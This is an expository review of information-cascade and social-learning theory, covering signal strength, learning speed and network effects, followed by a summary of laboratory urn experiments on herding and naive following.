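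Real reversals are easy to find but hard to interpret. The 1992 paper describes 84 corn growers in a New Mexico village who were offered a hybrid seed that yielded three times as much as their old one. None used it in 1945, 60 percent did in 1947, and only 3 percent did in 1949, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. But by then they had eaten the corn, which is much stronger evidence than one weak signal, so the reversal doesn't show that they had adopted the seed on little evidence.

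### Better-informed people and people who reveal their signals

A well-informed person who chooses first can start a cascade alone, but one who arrives later can break it. When the public odds in favor of a drug are 2.25, a doctor whose private signal has a precision above 0.69 will follow that signal. If everyone knows that the next doctor's precision is 0.7 and this doctor rejects the drug, the public belief drops to 49 percent, and the doctors after that use their own signals. If the doctor adopts it, the belief rises to 84 percent, and breaking the cascade would then take four contrary public signals of the ordinary kind instead of one. The number of people who have joined a cascade doesn't affect its strength unless some of them knew enough to have refused.

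People may not know in advance who is well informed, but Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that leaving a cascade can be a sign of strong evidence, so later people may follow the dissenter. Dissent can also come from someone who has seen more. In 1992 they imagined opposite cascades in France and Britain, and one person who could see both. If the two cascades rest on equally good evidence, they cancel out, and that person follows their own signal. If others see that choice, it could break one of the cascades.

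A doctor who is known to always follow private evidence can break a cascade without special expertise. If that doctor rejects the drug, the rejection has the same effect as publishing a negative signal.

In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) study how often such people, whom they call "revealers", must appear for the group to learn the truth. Each person in their model has some chance of being a revealer, and everyone else reasons correctly. The others know the chance at each position in the line but not who the revealers are. However, only a revealer would go against a cascade. With p at 0.6, revealers dissent 60 percent of the time if the cascade is wrong and 40 percent of the time if it is right, so over a long stretch the others can tell from the amount of dissent whether the cascade is right.

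There can be too many revealers, because they ignore good evidence from others. If one person in ten is always a revealer, at least 4 percent of choices will be wrong forever. There can also be too few. If they become rare so quickly that only a limited number ever appear, a wrong cascade may outlast the last of them. Peres and colleagues prove that the best rule in a very long line is a chance that falls in proportion to a person's position:

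chance of being a revealer = c / position

The constant c depends on signal precision, and their formula gives about 99 for p = 0.6 and about 15 for p = 0.75. At p = 0.6, the first 99 people should all reveal their signals, the 1,000th should do so with a chance of one in ten, and the 10,000th with a chance of one in a hundred. That makes about 560 revealers among the first 10,000 people, and a line ten times as long would need only about 230 more. The chance that a person chooses wrongly eventually falls to roughly 40 divided by their position, or 0.4 percent for the 10,000th. These rates apply as the line grows without limit, so they are of little use for a committee of twelve.

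Overconfidence is one explanation for why some people act on their own signals, even though people who follow a cascade are right more often. In a 2001 model by Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch, which Peres and colleagues compare with their own, some people, called "entrepreneurs", put too much weight on their own signals. They make worse choices for themselves but give the rest of the group evidence. To explain why overconfident people exist, Bernardo and Welch suggested that groups containing some of them do better.

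Modest overconfidence doesn't rule out a permanent mistake. A doctor who treats a signal of precision 0.6 as if it were 0.7 will break away from an ordinary cascade after a bad experience. But if that doctor has a good experience and adopts, the odds rise to 3.375, and the next equally overconfident doctor will follow the crowd regardless of their own experience. Only people who ignore the crowd completely keep supplying new evidence. In the 2001 simulations, the best share of such people shrank towards zero as the group grew, which fits the later proof.

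### When the state itself changes

So far, whether the drug works has not changed over time. In many applications the right answer can change, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic.

In a 1992 example by Bikhchandani and colleagues, behaviour changes more often than the state does. The state stays fixed for the first hundred people, then has a 10 percent chance of being redrawn and so a 5 percent chance of actually changing. Each person's signal is correct with probability 0.9, and people who are indifferent flip a coin. After a hundred people, a cascade is almost certainly under way, and the public belief that its action is right is 94 percent. The possible change in the state lowers this to just under 90 percent. A contrary signal therefore leaves the 101st person only 49 percent sure that the old action is right, and that person switches. If the 102nd person also has a contrary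 signal, a cascade starts in the other direction. The chance of a reversal is at least 9.35 percent, almost twice the chance that the state has changed.

Most of these reversals are improvements, although the paper presents this as a model of fads. In about half of the 9.35 percent, the original cascade was wrong and the state has not changed. About 4 more percentage points follow a real change in the state, and only about one reversal in ten abandons the right action.

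The example also depends on the tie rule and the value of p. If people with balanced evidence followed their own signals instead of tossing a coin, the old cascade would survive the 5 percent chance of a change. With p at 0.6, it would survive under either tie rule.

A state that keeps changing has a more dependable effect. Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social learning in a changing world*, let it switch with a small probability ε after each person's choice. During a cascade nobody learns anything new, and what people already know goes out of date:

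new public belief = (1 − ε) × old belief + ε × (1 − old belief)

If private signals are correct with probability p = 0.6, and the true state has a 1 percent chance (ε) of changing between one person and the next, a public belief of 69.2 percent falls to 68.8 percent after one person and 68.5 percent after two, and keeps drifting towards 50. At 60 percent, a contrary private signal matters again, so the cascade ends even though no new evidence has arrived. This takes at most about 32 people. If ε is 0.1 percent, a cascade can last for more than 300 people. More precise signals shorten it, to about ten people when p is 0.9 and ε is 1 percent. If ε is between one quarter and three quarters, the past is such a poor guide that no cascade ever forms.

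A long cascade can have weaker support than a short one because its evidence is older. A cascade can also end without reversing, since the next person's signal may well favor the old action.

People can be slow to notice a real change. *Stationary social learning in a changing environment* (2022) finds that when the state rarely changes, most people usually agree on an action, but they keep choosing it for a while after it stops being right. According to *Action Volatility in a Changing World* (2022), people also make the opposite error and switch actions when nothing has changed.

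### Why many majorities survive contrary evidence

Real majorities are often hard to change. Surgeons went on removing healthy tonsils for decades, and many professional opinions have outlasted one or two critical studies. If cascades are fragile, perhaps few of these majorities were cascades.

The theory predicts some of this stubbornness, since contrary evidence breaks a cascade only if it becomes public. Bad outcomes that doctors keep to themselves have no effect, and a negative study that only a few specialists read may have none either.

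Other majorities last because people would lose something by leaving them. Suppose a doctor loses 0.1 in reputation by rejecting a drug that everyone else prescribes, and adopting it gains 0.5 if it works and loses 0.5 if it doesn't. A doctor with a negative private signal will then keep adopting until the chance that the drug works falls to 40 percent, so breaking the cascade takes two contrary public signals instead of one. If the penalty grows with the size of the majority, so does the evidence required. A majority maintained by fear can still collapse, because people who stay silent may all speak up once a few others do.

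Past investment has a similar effect on people who have already chosen. A surgeon who has spent years learning an operation has more to lose by giving it up than a student who hasn't started. If investment holds a majority together, newcomers should be the first to leave it. Fear for their reputations would probably make newcomers slower to leave, since they often have the least standing to dissent.

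Cascades are even harder to break when people misread the majority. A doctor who sees twenty adoptions and mistakes them for twenty independent judgments puts the odds that the drug works at more than 3,000 to 1. This doctor would act on a negative private signal only after nineteen contrary public signals, rather than one. After a hundred adoptions, it would take ninety-nine. For people who make this mistake, a long cascade is harder to break than a short one, even though the evidence behind both is the same. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a 2016 model by Aislinn Bohren in which some people see earlier choices and others act alone. The choices of those who act alone eventually correct any wrong cascade if everyone has a roughly accurate idea of how common such people are. If people greatly overestimate their number, they read too much into the majority, which then tends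 to keep growing.

A majority of this kind can change its mind without any new evidence about the drug. In *Learning to Unlearn* (2025), some people learn to interpret earlier choices correctly. They then switch at once if those choices strongly favor the other action. If the choices favor it only weakly, these people switch when their own signals also favor it.

Caution can also keep a cascade going. People seldom know how good their predecessors' evidence was, and in a 2021 model by Chen, also covered in the survey, they judge each choice by its worst case. The worst case for leaving the majority is that the others knew a great deal. Joining looks safer because it means giving up only one weak signal. Cascades can then persist even if some people receive very strong private evidence.

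## When a long sequence of opinions reaches the truth, and how fast

In the basic model with p at 0.6, the thousandth doctor is right no more often than the tenth. Whether a longer line can do better depends mainly on how strong one person's evidence can be. Smith and Sørensen answered this question in 2000 for the case where there are two possible states and everyone wants the same thing and sees all earlier actions. If signals are unbounded, the line achieves asymptotic learning, meaning the probability that the next person acts correctly approaches one, but if signals are bounded, everyone may settle on the wrong action for good.

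### Bounded and unbounded signals

Signals are bounded if there is a limit to how sure a person can become from their own evidence alone, and unbounded if there is no such limit in either direction, even if very strong signals are rare.

In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues give one example of bounded signals and one of unbounded signals. In both, each doctor privately receives a number s between 0 and 1, and higher numbers favor the drug. In the bounded example, the probability density of s is 1/2 + s if the drug works and 3/2 − s if it doesn't. The strongest possible signal multiplies or divides the odds that the drug works by three, so a doctor who starts at even odds stays between 25 and 75 percent. In the unbounded example, the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s, so a signal multiplies the odds by s/(1 − s). This multiplier is 99 when s is 0.99, and it grows without limit as s approaches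 1.

Suppose the first doctors all adopt the drug. With the bounded signals, the public odds that it works approach but never reach 3 to 1, much as in the earlier investor example. The herd that eventually forms is right three times in four, however many people join it. With the unbounded signals, each adoption in an unbroken run adds two to the odds, so they are 25 to 1 after twelve adoptions and 201 to 1 after a hundred. If the next doctor rejects the drug, the odds fall to about 1 to 2, because only a doctor with a number below 0.005 would have rejected the drug after a hundred adoptions.

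The survey also states that with bounded signals and two actions, the public belief never reflects more evidence than two signals of the greatest possible strength, however long the line. If nobody's evidence can more than triple the odds, public odds that start even can never exceed 9 to 1. This makes the bounded case more useful for a real committee, provided someone can estimate how strong its members' evidence could be.

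### Why the public belief cannot stop halfway

The proof starts from the fact that the expected public belief after the next decision equals the current belief. After one adoption in the basic model, the belief is 60 percent. The next doctor adopts with probability 0.52, which raises the belief to 69 percent, and otherwise the belief falls to 50 percent. The probability-weighted average of these two outcomes is 60 percent. A process with this property is called a martingale.

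A martingale that stays between 0 and 100 percent must eventually settle. If the belief kept swinging between 40 and 60 percent forever, a gambler could repeatedly buy a bet on the drug at 40 and sell it at 60, making unlimited money from fair bets, which is impossible. Ivanik and Lukyanov (2026), in *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning*, use a more exact version of this argument. They show that the sum of the squared changes in the belief is, on average, at most μ(1 − μ), where μ is the starting belief. If the belief starts at 50 percent, this maximum is 0.25, which equals the sum for 25 changes of ten percentage points.

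Suppose the belief that the drug works settles at 90 percent. If signals are unbounded, a fixed share of doctors will still have evidence strong enough to make them reject the drug, and that share is larger if the drug doesn't work. Each new choice therefore adds roughly the same amount of evidence. Anyone who kept counting the rejections would eventually learn whether the drug works, so the belief could not have stayed at 90 percent. The same argument rules out every level except 0 and 100 percent.

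The public belief also cannot settle on certainty in the wrong state. Because everyone reasons correctly, the favored action is wrong in only one of every hundred cases when the public belief is 99 percent, and in one of every thousand when it is 99.9 percent. With bounded signals, the proof fails at an earlier step because the belief can settle at any level where no possible signal would change anyone's action.

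The theorem describes an endless line, so it implies little about a panel of twelve. With the unbounded signals above, the twelfth doctor is wrong about 5 percent of the time, while a doctor who could see all twelve signals would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If nobody could become more than 99 percent sure from their own evidence, the theorem's conclusion would reverse and permanent mistakes would be possible again. This limit would hardly affect the panel, though, because only one doctor in fifty had evidence that strong without it, and nearly four panels in five would contain no such doctor.

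### Stating exact probabilities

If people announce probabilities, those later in line can recover every earlier signal, as they can from the numerical guesses in Banerjee's variant, so the line can learn even if signals are weak and bounded. The benefit is modest for a small panel. With p at 0.6, the last of twelve doctors is right about 75 percent of the time if they state probabilities, compared with 69 percent if they only adopt or reject. The benefit is larger in longer lines because there is more evidence to recover.

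Lee showed in 1993 that wrong cascades can occur when people choose from a finite list of answers and try to minimize their squared error. Allowing infinitely many answers does not always prevent them. Bikhchandani and colleagues report a result by Ali (2018) that learning succeeds if even a small change in belief changes the action. In Banerjee's main model, people can name any number between 0 and 1, but only the exact right number earns anything. A slight doubt gives nobody a reason to move their guess a little, so a wrong cascade can still start.

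The same problem arises if people avoid the end of the scale. The survey considers people who can give any number from 0 to 0.75. With p at 0.6, once positive signals lead by four, a doctor says 0.75 whatever the next signal is. If the drug works, this is sure to happen eventually. If it doesn't, this still happens about 20 percent of the time, and every later doctor then says 0.75 too. Experts who dislike sounding too certain could create such a ceiling without any rule.

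### Seeing only some of the others

People rarely see everyone who came before them. Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, asked which patterns of observation still let a long sequence of people learn the truth. If everyone after the tenth person can see only the first ten, each of them has at most ten choices and one private signal to go on. Learning therefore requires "expanding observations", meaning that no fixed group remains the only source for people far down the line. If signals are also unbounded, the sequence learns as long as each person is almost certain to see someone fairly recent.

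Anyone can do at least as well as a predecessor by copying them, and can sometimes do better when their own evidence is strong. Suppose the signals are unbounded, as before, but each doctor sees only the opinion of the one immediately before. If that doctor is wrong with probability e, the next is wrong with probability e(1 − e). The error falls from 25 percent for the first doctor to 18.75 for the second, 15.2 for the third, and 6 for the twelfth. Seeing all eleven earlier opinions would lower the twelfth doctor's error only to about 5 percent.

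With bounded signals, most networks fail to reach the truth. According to *Social Learning with Endogenous Network Formation* (2015), they fail even if people can choose for free whom to watch, as long as each person can watch only a limited number of others. But Acemoglu and colleagues found that some random networks do reach the truth. This is probably because people who happen to see almost nobody serve as "sacrificial lambs", like those in Wolitzky's lecture.

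Guo, Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Robust Sequential Learning in Random Order Networks*, study groups whose members speak in a random order. If everyone can see everyone else, the usual cascade starts. Adding "guinea pigs", people who are each connected to only one other member, can be enough for almost everyone to learn the truth. The number of guinea pigs must keep growing as the group grows, but it can be a tiny share of the group. The theorem doesn't give the number a panel of twelve would need.

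They also show that a carefully chosen order can be fragile. In one of their networks, a central person sees four independent choices before acting. Many others then each see the central person's choice and that of one independent person, and a final observer sees all of their choices. If p is 0.75, the central person's choice shifts the odds by a factor of 8.7, while two contrary signals shift them by 9. People with two contrary signals therefore go against the central person, and the final observer gets plenty of evidence. If p is 0.8, the factors are 16.3 and 16, so everyone copies the central person and the observer learns nothing from the rest. In this network, giving each person better evidence can make the group worse at learning. By contrast, Guo and colleagues prove that a network that learns under random order still does so after a few people or connections change.

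### Three or more possible answers

With more than two possible states, even very informative signals may not identify the right one. Suppose a hazard is low, moderate or high, and each person takes one measurement with normally distributed errors. A very high reading can make someone nearly certain that the hazard is high, and a very low one that it is low. No reading can make someone nearly certain that it is moderate, because any reading extreme enough to rule out one end makes the other end more likely.

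*Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (Kartik, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that the line may still reach the right answer. In its simulation, the true state is the middle one, but people start out giving it only a 10 percent chance, against 35 percent for the low state and 55 percent for the high one. At first, no single reading could raise the middle state's probability above about 14 percent. The first person wrongly chooses one of the extremes. But someone who gets a very high reading can be sure that "low" is a worse choice than "moderate", and will abandon "low". After enough switching between the extremes, the middle action becomes attractive to someone, and the line eventually settles on it.

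Kartik and colleagues call the condition for this result "excludability". For any two actions, a person must be able to receive a signal that makes them as sure as you like that the first is better than the second. Whether the condition holds depends on what people want as well as on their evidence. Normally distributed errors satisfy it when higher states call for higher actions, as with the hazard. The theorem doesn't limit how long the switching lasts, so a panel could finish before anyone has chosen the right answer.

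Excludability can fail if one action is right at both extremes and another in the middle. *Herding with Multiple States* gives an example in which the outcome depends on people's initial beliefs. If they initially give the two extremes 21 percent each and the middle 57 percent, they can get stuck on the wrong action. A run of choices for the "extremes" action pushes the public belief towards one third for each state, where no signal would justify the other action. If they instead give one extreme 29 percent, the middle 50 percent and the other extreme 21 percent, the same run makes the first extreme increasingly more likely than the other. The public belief then never reaches the region where people ignore their signals, and they learn which action is right.

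This disproved a conjecture that Kartik and colleagues had made in a working paper. With two states and a finite list of actions, by contrast, the starting belief never affects whether wrong herds are possible, as long as it rules neither state out. In the new example, a line that starts outside the stuck region can fail only from an exceptional set of starting beliefs, such as those with exactly equal extremes. A slight change in the signals can also make failure possible from every starting belief. No real panel knows its members' beliefs or evidence that precisely, so the example is more useful as a reason not to rely on the two-state theorem than as a guide to what a panel should believe at the start.

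### How slowly certainty comes

Learning eventually may take far too long to be useful. If people could see each other's signals, the logarithm of the odds on the truth would grow in proportion to the number of people. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, proved that it always grows more slowly when they see only actions. For normally distributed signals with means of +1 and −1 and standard deviation σ, it eventually grows like

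log odds ≈ (2√2 / σ) × √(log of the number of people)

The next table shows the odds that a unanimous line is right under three kinds of signal. The "evenly spread" signals are the unbounded ones from the survey, where every level of private confidence is equally likely. In every column, a person acting alone is right 75 percent of the time.

| People who all chose the same action | Positive or negative signals | Normal signals | Evenly spread signals | Any of these, if people chose separately |
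|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 to 1 | 21 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 530,000 to 1 |
| 100 | 9 to 1 | 78 to 1 | 201 to 1 | 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> to 1 |
| 1,000 | 9 to 1 | about 225 to 1 | 2,001 to 1 | over 10<sup>400</sup> to 1 |

For a panel of twelve, whether people saw each other's choices matters much more than whether signals are bounded. The values in the first three columns differ widely only for long sequences.

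Hann-Caruthers and colleagues found that when signals are normally distributed, the average time until the last mistake is infinite, although the mistakes always stop eventually. The average is infinite because there is a small chance of a very long run of wrong opinions, since the evidence needed to break such a run is rare. Opinions seldom switch back and forth many times. If strong signals are common enough, the average time is finite.

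Another way to measure speed is to count the people who choose wrongly. Rosenberg and Vieille (2019) call learning efficient if the expected number is finite. As Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) explain in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, Rosenberg and Vieille's test uses F(x), the share of people whose own evidence leaves them with a belief below x. Learning is efficient if the integral of 1/F(x) from 0 to 1 is finite. For the evenly spread signals, F(x) equals x, so the integral is infinite and learning is inefficient.

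The expected number of mistakes is infinite over an endless line of people, but it grows slowly. With these signals, on average at most about five of the first thousand people choose wrongly, and at most about twelve of the first million. If everyone acted alone, 250 of the first thousand would be wrong. "Inefficient" is therefore a poor description of the outcome for a group of ordinary size.

Brandl and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of unbounded signals, an organizer with a finite budget cannot make inefficient learning efficient by hiding some choices or paying people to dissent. Precise information about earlier choices leads people to ignore their own signals, while vague information leads to more mistakes. Paying people to go against the majority could work if the organizer could keep offering substantial payments forever. Few people would collect them, so actual spending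 could be as low as the organizer liked. The result does not rule out a benefit from hiding early choices in a finite group, such as the hundred doctors in the earlier example.

The results so far assume that evidence is free. Ivanik and Lukyanov show that if checking has a fixed cost, the expected number of people who check is limited, however long the line. If the cost to each person is equivalent to losing five percentage points of accuracy, that number is at most 0.25/0.05², or 100. At ten points, it is at most 25. A reward for choosing the less popular action can encourage more checking, but if it is too large, people go against the majority without checking.

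### Groups that keep meeting

Members of a real group often act more than once and get new evidence in between. Each would then eventually learn the truth even alone, so the question is how much faster they learn by watching each other.

*Rational Groupthink* (2014), by Harel, Mossel and colleagues, models a group whose members each receive a new signal every period and see one another's actions. With normal signals, a group of any size eventually learns more slowly than four people who share their signals. The limit is also about four people when signals are either positive or negative and are correct with probability 0.6. In a group of a thousand, more than 99 percent of the evidence is wasted.

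The cause is an early consensus. Each member sees that nobody else has dissented, takes this as further support for the consensus, and needs still stronger evidence to disagree. Harel and colleagues prove that if a wrong consensus lasts long enough, every member's own signals will almost certainly point to the right answer while all the members keep choosing the wrong one. This can't happen in a simple cascade, where each person has only one signal and some of those signals are bound to be misleading.

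These are long-run rates, but groups can lose information in the early rounds too. Harel and colleagues also consider a very large group whose members have very weak signals. An observer who saw all the signals from one period would be right 84 percent of the time. The first round's majority is right about 79 percent of the time, and everyone then almost certainly follows it for any fixed number of rounds. If members had pooled their signals, they would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time after ten rounds. For a large panel of this kind, repeated votes would add almost nothing to the first one unless members also shared their evidence.

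*Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2021) extends the limit on learning speed to people who see only their neighbors and who may act against their immediate interest to learn more later. The result requires only that information can travel from anyone to anyone else, directly or through others. If each new signal is correct 90 percent of the time, a thousand people learn no faster than ten who pool their evidence.

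The limit of ten is almost uninformative for a panel of twelve, because the two numbers are so close. The limit of four for normal signals is more informative, because it means that twelve people who see only each other's votes will in the long run need at least three times as long as they would if they shared their signals. Huang and colleagues also calculated results for the first ten periods when people are arranged in a line and each watches the neighbors on either side. However long the line was, the people in it were right less often in each period than five people sharing signals would have been.

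### Messages passed from person to person

Sharing evidence helps only if it arrives intact. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, study reports that pass through a chain of people, each of whom may accidentally or deliberately reverse them. If the chance of a reversal at each step is μ in either direction, a report that has gone through t steps is correct with probability

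(1 + (1 − 2μ)<sup>t</sup>) / 2

If each person who passes on a report has a 10 percent chance of reversing it, the report is right 90 percent of the time after one step, 66 percent after five and 55 percent after ten. A listener who knows the reversal rate can compensate by hearing from more independent chains. The number required grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2μ)<sup>2t</sup>, where μ is the reversal rate and t is the number of steps. This factor is about 87 for ten steps and 7,500 for twenty. If each person also has only an even chance of passing the report on, the factor for ten steps rises to about 89,000.

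A listener who is even slightly unsure about the reversal rates may not be able to learn the truth from any number of chains. Suppose 55 percent of a million ten-step reports say that a drug works. The listener should expect this result if the drug works and people reverse 10 percent of reports in each direction at each step, but also if the drug doesn't work and people turn 12.4 percent of negative reports into positive ones and 7.6 percent of positive reports into negative ones. More reports wouldn't help the listener tell these cases apart, because both produce about 55 percent.

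Most of the loss of information comes from the number of steps a report passes through. After a single step with those uneven rates, 92 percent of reports would be positive if the drug worked and 12 percent if it didn't, so the listener could easily tell the two cases apart. When panel members describe their own evidence to each other, the listeners are one step from that evidence. If they repeat what they have heard elsewhere, their reports may already have passed through many steps, and nobody on the panel may know how many.

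## Laboratory experiments on cascades

In a laboratory, researchers know every participant's private signal, so they can tell when someone follows the majority against their own evidence. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt did this in an experiment they published in 1997, and most later studies are variations on it.

The experiment uses two urns and six participants. Urn A holds two light balls and one dark one, and urn B holds two dark balls and one light one. Out of the participants' sight, the experimenter throws a die to pick one of the urns, with equal chances, and empties it into an unmarked container. The participants then come up one at a time in random order. Each draws a ball, looks at it in private, puts it back and guesses which urn it came from. Everyone hears the guess. After the sixth guess, the experimenter reveals the urn and pays $2 to each person who was right. A session has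 15 such rounds.

The state is which urn is in use, and signal precision is two thirds, so each ball doubles or halves the odds that it is urn A. Suppose the experimenter is using urn B, and the six draws are light, light, dark, dark, dark and dark. The first two people guess A, making the public odds 4 to 1 in favor of A. The third person's dark ball lowers those odds to 2 to 1, so A is still the better guess, and the last three people face the same choice. All six should therefore guess A, although their balls together favor B by 4 to 1. In theory, one cascade in five will be wrong at this precision.

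*Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) compares Anderson and Holt's results with those from much longer sequences. A working version of the paper covers 45 of the original rounds. In 64 percent of them, a cascade formed and lasted until the sixth person, and in 27 percent one formed but broke. People went against a cascade more than a quarter of the time when their ball contradicted it, and nearly 5 percent of the time when their ball agreed with it.

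These two rates give a rough estimate of how much evidence each additional follower provided. If they are 25 and 5 percent, someone joins a correct cascade with probability 0.88 and a wrong one with probability 0.82. One more follower multiplies the odds that the cascade is correct by about 1.08, so it takes nine followers to provide as much evidence as one ball. In the basic model, followers would provide no evidence. A dissenter provides more evidence than a follower, because one departure divides the odds by about 1.6.

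Agreement in these experiments is therefore often a herd in which private signals still have some effect. To separate herds from cascades, Boğaçhan Çelen and Shachar Kariv replaced the two colors of ball with a continuous signal. Each person gets a private number between −10 and 10. Action A is right if everyone's numbers add up to more than zero, and B is right if they add up to less. Before seeing their own number, people state a cutoff above which they will choose A. Someone who sets the cutoff at −10 will choose A whatever the number is, and so is in a cascade. Someone who sets it at −7 and then draws a 3 also chooses A, but is not in a cascade, because they would have chosen B with a −8.

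With these signals, perfectly rational people would form herds but never cascades, like the investors in the earlier example. After one person chooses A, the next should set a cutoff of −5, because the first person's number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, so it averages 5. After two choices of A the cutoff should be −7.5, and after three it should be −8.75.

### Longer sequences

A sequence of six people is too short to show whether a cascade will last. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, used sequences of ten, and Goeree and colleagues calculate that a cascade formed and survived to the end in 62 percent of Hung and Plott's 89 sequences. Hung and Plott also tested a version that rewarded people for conforming.

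Goeree and his co-authors used sequences of 20 and 40 students from Caltech and UCLA. Each urn held nine balls, split either five to four or six to three, so a single draw indicated the correct urn with probability 5/9 or 2/3. A correct guess paid $1 and a wrong one 10 cents. They counted a cascade as starting when one urn led by two choices, and as breaking when someone chose the other urn. The break cut the lead to one, and a new cascade could then form in either direction.

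| | Precision 5/9, 20 people | Precision 5/9, 40 people | Precision 2/3, 20 people | Precision 2/3, 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 116 | 56 | 90 | 60 |
| Sequences whose first cascade never broke | 5 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Average number of cascades per sequence | 3.5 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Average number of followers before a break | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| Wrong cascades that gave way to a right one | 23% | 11% | 31% | 20% |
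| Right cascades that gave way to a wrong one | 7% | 6% | 9% | 1% |

The basic model predicts that each sequence will have one cascade, which lasts to the end. In the experiment, all 322 sequences produced a cascade, but the first one lasted to the end in only 25. Of the people who broke a cascade, 84 percent had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so the breaks weren't random mistakes. Their choices gave others new evidence, which is why wrong cascades reversed much more often than right ones. Later cascades were also right more often than earlier ones.

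Most wrong cascades that broke were followed by another wrong one. Cascades did correct themselves, but slowly, and 40 people were often too few for the correction to finish.

The proposed explanation departs from the basic model in two ways. First, people make errors, more often when an error costs little, and everyone allows for this. Second, people give their own ball too much weight. The model fit the data best when people were assumed to count their own ball as about two and a half balls.

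If a ball points to the right answer two thirds of the time, counting it this way shifts the odds by a factor of about 5.5 instead of 2. A third person who sees two guesses for A, which together give odds of 4 to 1, will then follow their own ball if it contradicts those guesses. If everyone understood this and made no other errors, a cascade would start only once one option led by three guesses, and it would be right eight times in nine instead of four in five.

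### How strong the evidence from others must be

In 2010 Georg Weizsäcker pooled the data from many urn experiments to measure how reluctant people are to follow others. For each combination of earlier guesses and private signal, he estimated how often a person would have been right to go against that signal. Someone who wants to be right should go against the signal whenever this share exceeds 50 percent, but he found that people on average began to do so only at 68 percent. When following others was the better choice, they did it 44 percent of the time.

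*Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012) argues that these figures overstate the problem. Weizsäcker had estimated signal precision from the balls that people happened to draw, although the experimenters had told participants the true value. In four datasets, his method wrongly implied that the first person would do better to bet against their own ball.

Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors repeated the analysis with the true precisions, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, most of them from the same experiments. The threshold fell from 68 to 61 percent. When people should have followed others, they did so 60 percent of the time and earned 87 percent of what the best choice would have paid. When they should have followed their own signal, they did so 92 percent of the time and earned 93 percent.

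With precision at two thirds, a threshold of 61 percent means that people abandon their own contrary ball only when the evidence from others reaches odds of about 3.1 to 1, though anything above 2 to 1 should be enough. Two guesses that faithfully reflected two balls would give odds of 4 to 1, which is enough under this threshold but just short of the roughly 4.3 to 1 that Weizsäcker's figure implies. With the correction, the typical person therefore follows two clear predecessors instead of resisting them.

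### Naive followers

Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed a theory in which people make the opposite error and follow others too much. Their naive followers treat each earlier action as independent evidence, so in a long line they can become certain of the wrong state.

The urn task is a poor test of this theory because a rational person and a naive one usually make the same guess. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2015) designed a task in which rational and naive answers differ. Each participant receives the number of heads minus the number of tails in 100 simulated coin flips, and must announce the sum of their own number and all earlier participants' numbers. Suppose the numbers are 6, 4, −2 and 0. The correct announcements are 6, 10, 8 and 8, which participants can work out by adding their own number to the last announcement. A naive third person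 instead adds their own number to both earlier announcements and says 14, and a naive fourth person then adds all three and says 30.

When the 12 participants in a session took turns, about 75 percent of the announcements followed the correct rule. From the third turn on, correct announcements outnumbered fully naive ones by 14 to 1. Participants earned 76 percent of the maximum, compared with the 71 percent they would have earned by announcing only their own numbers.

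Participants did much worse when four people announced at once. If the first four numbers add up to 8, each of the next four people correctly includes that 8, so their announcements contain it four times and anyone in the third group has to subtract it three times. From the third group on, fully naive announcements outnumbered correct ones by three to two. On average, participants would have earned more by ignoring everyone else.

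Experts rarely give their opinions strictly one after another. More often, people hear several opinions that draw on the same earlier ones, so the four-at-a-time version of the experiment is probably the better guide to expert discussions. The paper acknowledges that adding up numbers may be unlike judging opinions. Repetition might be easier to notice in real settings than in the experiment, or harder.

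### Too little weight on a few, too much on many

The two errors can occur in the same people. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018), seven participants guessed publicly in turn, each with a signal of precision 0.67. Others watched and guessed privately, with signals of precision 0.57, 0.67 or 0.86. Because nobody saw the private guesses, the researchers could examine how people responded to a majority without changing what later participants saw.

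A run of public guesses, however long, never carried more information than about two signals. People with the strongest signals should therefore always have followed them. On average, however, they abandoned their signals once contrary guesses outnumbered supporting ones by four, and they would have earned more if they had seen no guesses at all. People with the weakest signals relied too much on them. When one guess contradicted their signal, they followed the guess only slightly more often than the signal, although the incentive to follow the guess was 1.75 times as strong.

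One habit could produce both mistakes. Suppose people treat every guess as independent but value each at odds of 1.6 instead of the 2 that a first guess deserves. One guess then barely outweighs the weakest signal, which has odds of 1.33. Four guesses appear to have combined odds of 6.6, enough to outweigh even the strongest signal, which has odds of 6, although the true odds for the run are no more than about 4. Real participants varied much more than this, dividing almost equally into successful learners, people who conformed too much and people who dissented too much.

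Following others too readily may cost people more than trusting their own signals too much. March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer (2012), in *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?*, found both errors in a single large experiment, and participants lost a much larger share of their earnings to naive herding.

The experiments suggest that people early in a sequence rely on their own evidence more than they should, which slows cascades down and helps to correct them. As a majority grows, people give it more weight than its evidence justifies. Laboratory cascades are therefore most fragile at the beginning, whereas in the basic model they are equally fragile at any length.

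### When copying helps

Copying others can also correct mistakes in interpreting evidence that everyone already has. In *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues put people in groups of eight for games of 20 rounds. In each round, everyone guessed the color of an urn and then drew a new ball, which matched the urn's color with probability 0.6. Some groups could see all the balls their members had drawn, while others could also see everyone's past guesses.

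The guesses added no information about the urn, so they should have made no difference to perfectly rational people. People who saw them were nonetheless right about 5 percent more often. The benefit was clearest when the two colors were nearly balanced. In those cases, people who saw the guesses chose the color that had come up more often 79 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent when guesses were hidden. When one color was well ahead, people paid little attention to the guesses.

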